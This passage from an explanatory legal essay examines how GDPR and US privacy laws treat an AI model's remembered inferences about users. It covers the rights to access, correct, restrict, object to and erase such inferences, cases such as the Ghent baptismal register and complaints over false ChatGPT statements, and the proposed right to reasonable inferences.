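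Inferences that reveal health, religion or sexual orientation get extra protection, but inferences about Dana's career plans do not. In October 2026 Norway's regulator fined Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, €8.6 million over data that included people's use of a dating app for gay, bisexual, trans and queer people. The regulator found that the data could reveal users' sexual orientation, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

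### What "accurate" means for a guess

Article 5 requires a company to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. The company must be able to show that it complied.

In *Nowak*, the Court judged accuracy by the purpose of the data. A wrong answer in an exam script is accurate data, because the script exists to show what the candidate knew. But the data would be inaccurate if someone mixed up the scripts and attributed another candidate's answers to Nowak. If the resignation letter was for Dana's brother, the assistant has made a similar mistake, though the case did not involve conclusions drawn by software.

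Häuselmann and Custers infer from *Nowak* that how accurate an inference must be depends on what is at stake. Netflix can make rough guesses about which films someone will like, while an employer or lender needs better evidence. The same guess about Dana might therefore be accurate enough for choosing which articles to show her, but not for a record that her employer can search.

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advises that a recorded opinion is not inaccurate just because the person disagrees with it or because it later proves wrong. The record must make clear that the statement is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose opinion it is. For example, a doctor's mistaken first diagnosis can stay in a patient's notes because it accurately records what the doctor thought at the time. If the patient challenges an opinion, the ICO recommends adding a note of the challenge and the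 reasons for it.

In its AI guidance, *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says organisations should label an AI system's conclusions about people as statistically informed guesses and record their provenance. If a wrong inference may affect someone, that person can ask the organisation to add information that counters it. The guidance is not a statutory code, and the ICO is reviewing it because UK law changed in 2025.

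If Dana is staying, an entry that presents "wants to leave her job" as a fact is probably misleading under this guidance. But "the assistant guessed from three requests that she wants to leave" would still be accurate as a record of the guess. A company might satisfy the accuracy rule by relabelling the entry this way, yet still give her advice that assumes she is leaving. Zuiderveen Borgesius and Hallinan (2020), in *Opinions can be incorrect! In our opinion*, argue that the accuracy principle applies to opinions themselves, which would make relabelling a weaker defence.

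Most of the large American AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish regulator's guidance matters here. The Data Protection Commission's *What can I do if I find personal data held about me* advises that an organisation need not change or erase a third party's opinion, but can add a statement of disagreement from the person the opinion is about. Its examples are witness statements about a car crash or alleged bullying. There is a reason to keep those statements, because they record what a witness reported, but that reason doesn't apply to an assistant's guess.

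### Getting a copy and asking for a correction

Dana has to find an entry before she can dispute it. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data, and she doesn't have to prove anything to get it. ChatGPT users used this right to get the 2,050 entries that researchers later studied. According to Häuselmann and Custers, the copy should include data the company generated itself, but companies often withhold inferences as trade secrets. On a work account, the employer is normally the organisation legally responsible for the data, so Dana would have to send her request to the employer she may be planning to leave.

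Article 16 gives Dana a right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding her own statement. The ICO advises that a request can be spoken or written, can go to any part of the organisation, and need not mention the law. If Dana types "that's wrong, please correct it" into the chat, she has arguably made a valid request, and the company normally has one month to respond. The ICO wrote this advice with human staff in mind, but a cautious designer would make sure the software recognises such messages.

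Scholars disagree about whether Article 16 covers inferences. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, read the Court's rulings as excluding opinions and assessments from correction. In a case about credit scores, an adviser to the Court suggested that people could correct only the data used to calculate a score. Under that limit, Dana would have nothing to correct, because she did ask for all three things. Häuselmann and Custers reply that Article 16 covers all inaccurate personal data, and that the Court did not adopt the adviser's limit.

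Even if Article 16 applies, Dana has to show that the entry is wrong. Häuselmann and Custers conclude from European and national cases that she needs objectively verifiable evidence. Such evidence is easy to provide for a date of birth, but nobody can check "will resign by June" before June. For an emotion, the only evidence is the person's own word, which Häuselmann and Custers think would not meet the standard. Dana would have the same problem disputing an entry about what she wants, even though she is best placed to know.

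The Court has since limited what evidence an authority can demand, at least for gender. In *Deldits* (2025), a transgender man with refugee status in Hungary asked the authorities to correct his gender in the asylum register. The Court ruled that they could require relevant and sufficient evidence, but not proof of surgery. He had supplied medical certificates, so the case doesn't establish that a person's word is enough. By analogy, a company could reasonably ask Dana whose letter it was, but shouldn't demand a statement from her employer.

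If the company rejects a user's request, it has to give reasons and tell her how to complain. The ICO also recommends adding a note that she disputes the entry. A company that has already investigated may refuse further requests if she keeps making the same unsubstantiated claims. It can't refuse just because she asks twice, since it may have handled the first request badly.

### Complaints about false statements by ChatGPT

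Some disputes over the right to correction concern false statements that ChatGPT generates about people, rather than what it remembers about its users. In April 2023 Italy's regulator told OpenAI to let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and said that it could not yet correct such errors.

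In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that blocking it would also block other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The story included his real home town. By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story, but noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model. Adding web search changed the product but did not settle what Article 16 requires.

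In May 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled on a similar error under defamation law. ChatGPT had generated an answer for a journalist that wrongly said Mark Walters, a radio host, stood accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact.

OpenAI's argument that it cannot correct a model is much weaker for memory, because the company can edit the text of a memory entry. The warning that persuaded the Georgia court would not help OpenAI much either, since Article 5 applies to the stored entry whether or not anyone believes it.

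### Stopping use during the dispute

Article 18 lets Dana restrict the use of data while the company checks whether it is accurate. She only has to contest its accuracy. The company may keep storing the data, but can't otherwise use it without her consent, except for purposes such as legal claims or protecting another person's rights. It must tell her before it lifts the restriction. The ICO recommends restricting disputed data even if the person hasn't asked.

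This amounts to a temporary flag. For an assistant, it probably means withholding the entry from the model that writes answers, because giving the model the entry with an instruction to ignore it still uses the data.

### Objecting to an inference that may be true

If Dana is leaving and wants privacy, an objection under Article 21 suits her better than a request for correction, because she doesn't have to claim that the inference is false. She has to give grounds relating to her own situation, but they need not confirm the inference. For example, she could point out that her employer can search the account. The company must then stop processing the inference unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests.

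This right applies when the company's legal basis for using the data is its own "legitimate interests" or a public task. If the company relies on Dana's consent, she can withdraw it. If it argues that it needs the data to fulfil its contract with her, Article 21 doesn't apply. But according to European Law Blog's *The General Data Protection Regulation and Free Movement*, the Court ruled in *Mousse* that such data must be objectively indispensable to the contract. The company's argument may therefore fail, because an assistant can answer Dana's questions without a stored guess about her job.

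An objection may also stop the company from making the same inference again. In October 2026 France's regulator published guidance on companies that infer people's business email addresses from their names and employers. It recommends that they stop trying to infer a person's address once that person objects. The guidance covers only email addresses, but the same principle applied to an assistant would require the company to delete the entry and prevent the assistant from inferring it again.

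### Erasure and the Ghent baptismal register

Article 17 entitles Dana to erasure on several grounds, including a successful objection, withdrawn consent where no other legal basis remains, or unlawful use of the data. Inaccuracy alone isn't one of them. Article 5 still requires the company to correct or erase data it knows to be wrong, but the company can choose to correct the entry even if Dana wants it erased.

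A pending case may decide whether a company can respond to a valid erasure request by marking the data instead of erasing it. A Belgian man, baptised in 1955, asked the Catholic diocese of Ghent to remove him from its records. *EU court adviser says Diocese of Ghent may have to erase* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the diocese struck through his details but left them legible, and noted that he had left the Church. Belgium's regulator ordered erasure. Ireland's regulator, however, had accepted an added statement in baptismal registers, according to BvD's *Pursuing Religion Is a Fundamental Right, but So Is Data Protection*.

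On 1 October 2026 Laila Medina, an Advocate General who advises the Court, concluded that crossing out an entry does not erase it if the text is still legible. In her view, the Church may keep the man's details after he objects only if it demonstrates compelling grounds or meets strict conditions for archiving. If it has to erase them, it must make his identity illegible but may keep the record that a baptism took place on that date.

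The opinion doesn't bind the judges, who may rule in late 2026 or early 2027. According to The Pillar's *EU bishops* (2026), a commission of Catholic bishops objects that national courts have consistently accepted annotation. The bishops also argue that the entries contain data about parents and godparents, who have an interest in an intact record.

If the Court follows Medina, an entry reading "wants to leave her job (disputed)" would not satisfy a valid request for erasure. A denial record that quotes the claim would not satisfy it either, unless the company had a separate legal basis for keeping that record. The safest basis is Dana's agreement, which is another reason to ask her before storing a note. An assistant's maker would find it harder than a church would to show a compelling reason for keeping the original claim.

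### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU is considering amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not adopted one as of 24 November, so the existing rules still apply.

Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the Council would keep the definition of personal data but clarify when coded data counts as personal. Coded data could be personal for a company that can identify the person but not for an outside recipient that can't. This clarification would probably change little for a memory entry attached to a user's account.

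Another proposed article, 88bis, could matter more. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's claim that companies using personal data for AI would be presumed to have an overriding legitimate interest. The proposed text mentions the right to object, but critics say this adds no protection because the right already exists. If more companies relied on legitimate interests instead of consent, Dana would need to object under Article 21 more often and might find it harder to succeed.

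### California

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a business draws to profile someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour or attitudes. An assistant's inference that a user wants to leave her job fits this definition well. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even when the business generated them internally.

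When a Californian asks a business to correct information, the business weighs the totality of the circumstances, including the nature of the information, how the business obtained it and any documents. It may refuse if it decides the information is more likely than not accurate. In the worked example, the inference was still 56% likely to be true after Dana's denial, so a business that accepted that figure could refuse to correct it, even though an assistant that weighed the harm of a mistake would stop acting on it.

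The person's word may be enough if the business is not the source of the information and has no documents to support it. This helps less with an inference, because the business is the source and has the chats. The right to deletion may not help either, because it covers information a business collected from the consumer, and the business arguably created the inference itself. But a business can choose to delete disputed information instead of correcting it if deletion doesn't harm the person or the person agrees.

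### Statements of disagreement in medical and credit records

Under HIPAA, the US health records law, patients can ask a provider to amend their records. The provider may refuse if it decides the record is accurate and complete. The patient can then submit a statement of disagreement, and the provider may write a rebuttal. The provider must attach or link these documents to the disputed record and include the statement, or an accurate summary, whenever it discloses that record.

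This lets later readers see the dispute but doesn't restrict how they use the record, so it is weaker than a flag in an assistant's memory. A doctor can read both sides and ask the patient, but a language model may act on the original claim, as happened in the experiments with retracted preferences.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act is stricter. When someone disputes an item in their credit file, the agency must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. It must also have reasonable procedures to keep deleted items from reappearing. A deleted item can return only if its supplier certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the agency must then notify the person.

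If the investigation doesn't resolve the dispute, the person can add a brief statement, which the agency may limit to 100 words if it helps the person write it. Later reports must normally note the dispute and include the statement or a clear summary of it.

Neither law covers an ordinary chat assistant's memory of its users. If the credit rule did apply, the assistant's maker would have to verify that Dana wants to leave. It couldn't do that without her help, so it would have to delete the entry.

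| Rule | Who has to show what | Result | Application to assistant memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR accuracy (5) | The company shows that it took reasonable steps | Correct or erase; perhaps keep if labelled as a guess | Applies; the effect of a label is unsettled |
| GDPR rectification (16) | The person shows that the entry is wrong | Correct, or keep with a statement | Disputed for inferences |
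| GDPR restriction (18) | The person only contests accuracy | Flag during the check | Applies; withholding the entry from the model is an interpretation |
| GDPR objection (21) | The person gives grounds; the company must show compelling ones to continue | Stop use, then erase on request | Depends on the company's legal basis |
| GDPR erasure (17) | The person needs a listed ground; the company must justify an exception | Erase | The Ghent ruling may decide whether marking is enough |
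| California correction | The business weighs the evidence and may refuse if the entry is probably accurate | Keep, correct or erase | Covers inferences; the weight of a user's word is unclear |
| US medical records | The provider decides whether the record is accurate | Keep, with the disagreement attached | Does not apply to ordinary assistants |
| US credit files | The agency must verify the item | Erase if unverified; otherwise keep, marked as disputed | Does not apply |

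### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, called inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over them than over the data they supply. They proposed requiring companies to justify "high-risk" inferences before drawing them, meaning those that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but influence important decisions, such as whether to grant a loan.

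The company would have to explain why the source data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. People could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. This would shift much of the burden of proof from the person to the company, which has the records and knows the method.

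Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, intellectual property, freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. Häuselmann and Custers doubt that it would solve the problem of unverifiable predictions, because a company could easily claim that its methods are reliable. Matsumi and Solove argue that the real issue is whether such predictions are fair and whether they cause unwarranted harm, which judging them true or false cannot settle.

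The proposal might also not cover what an assistant remembers from everyday use. Career advice is not a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, so Dana would probably have to argue that the inference damages her privacy. That would be easier to argue if she were using a work account. The company could then reply that her three requests make the inference reasonable, even if it is false. Dana would need the right to challenge the inference afterwards, and a rule that her explanation counts as evidence.
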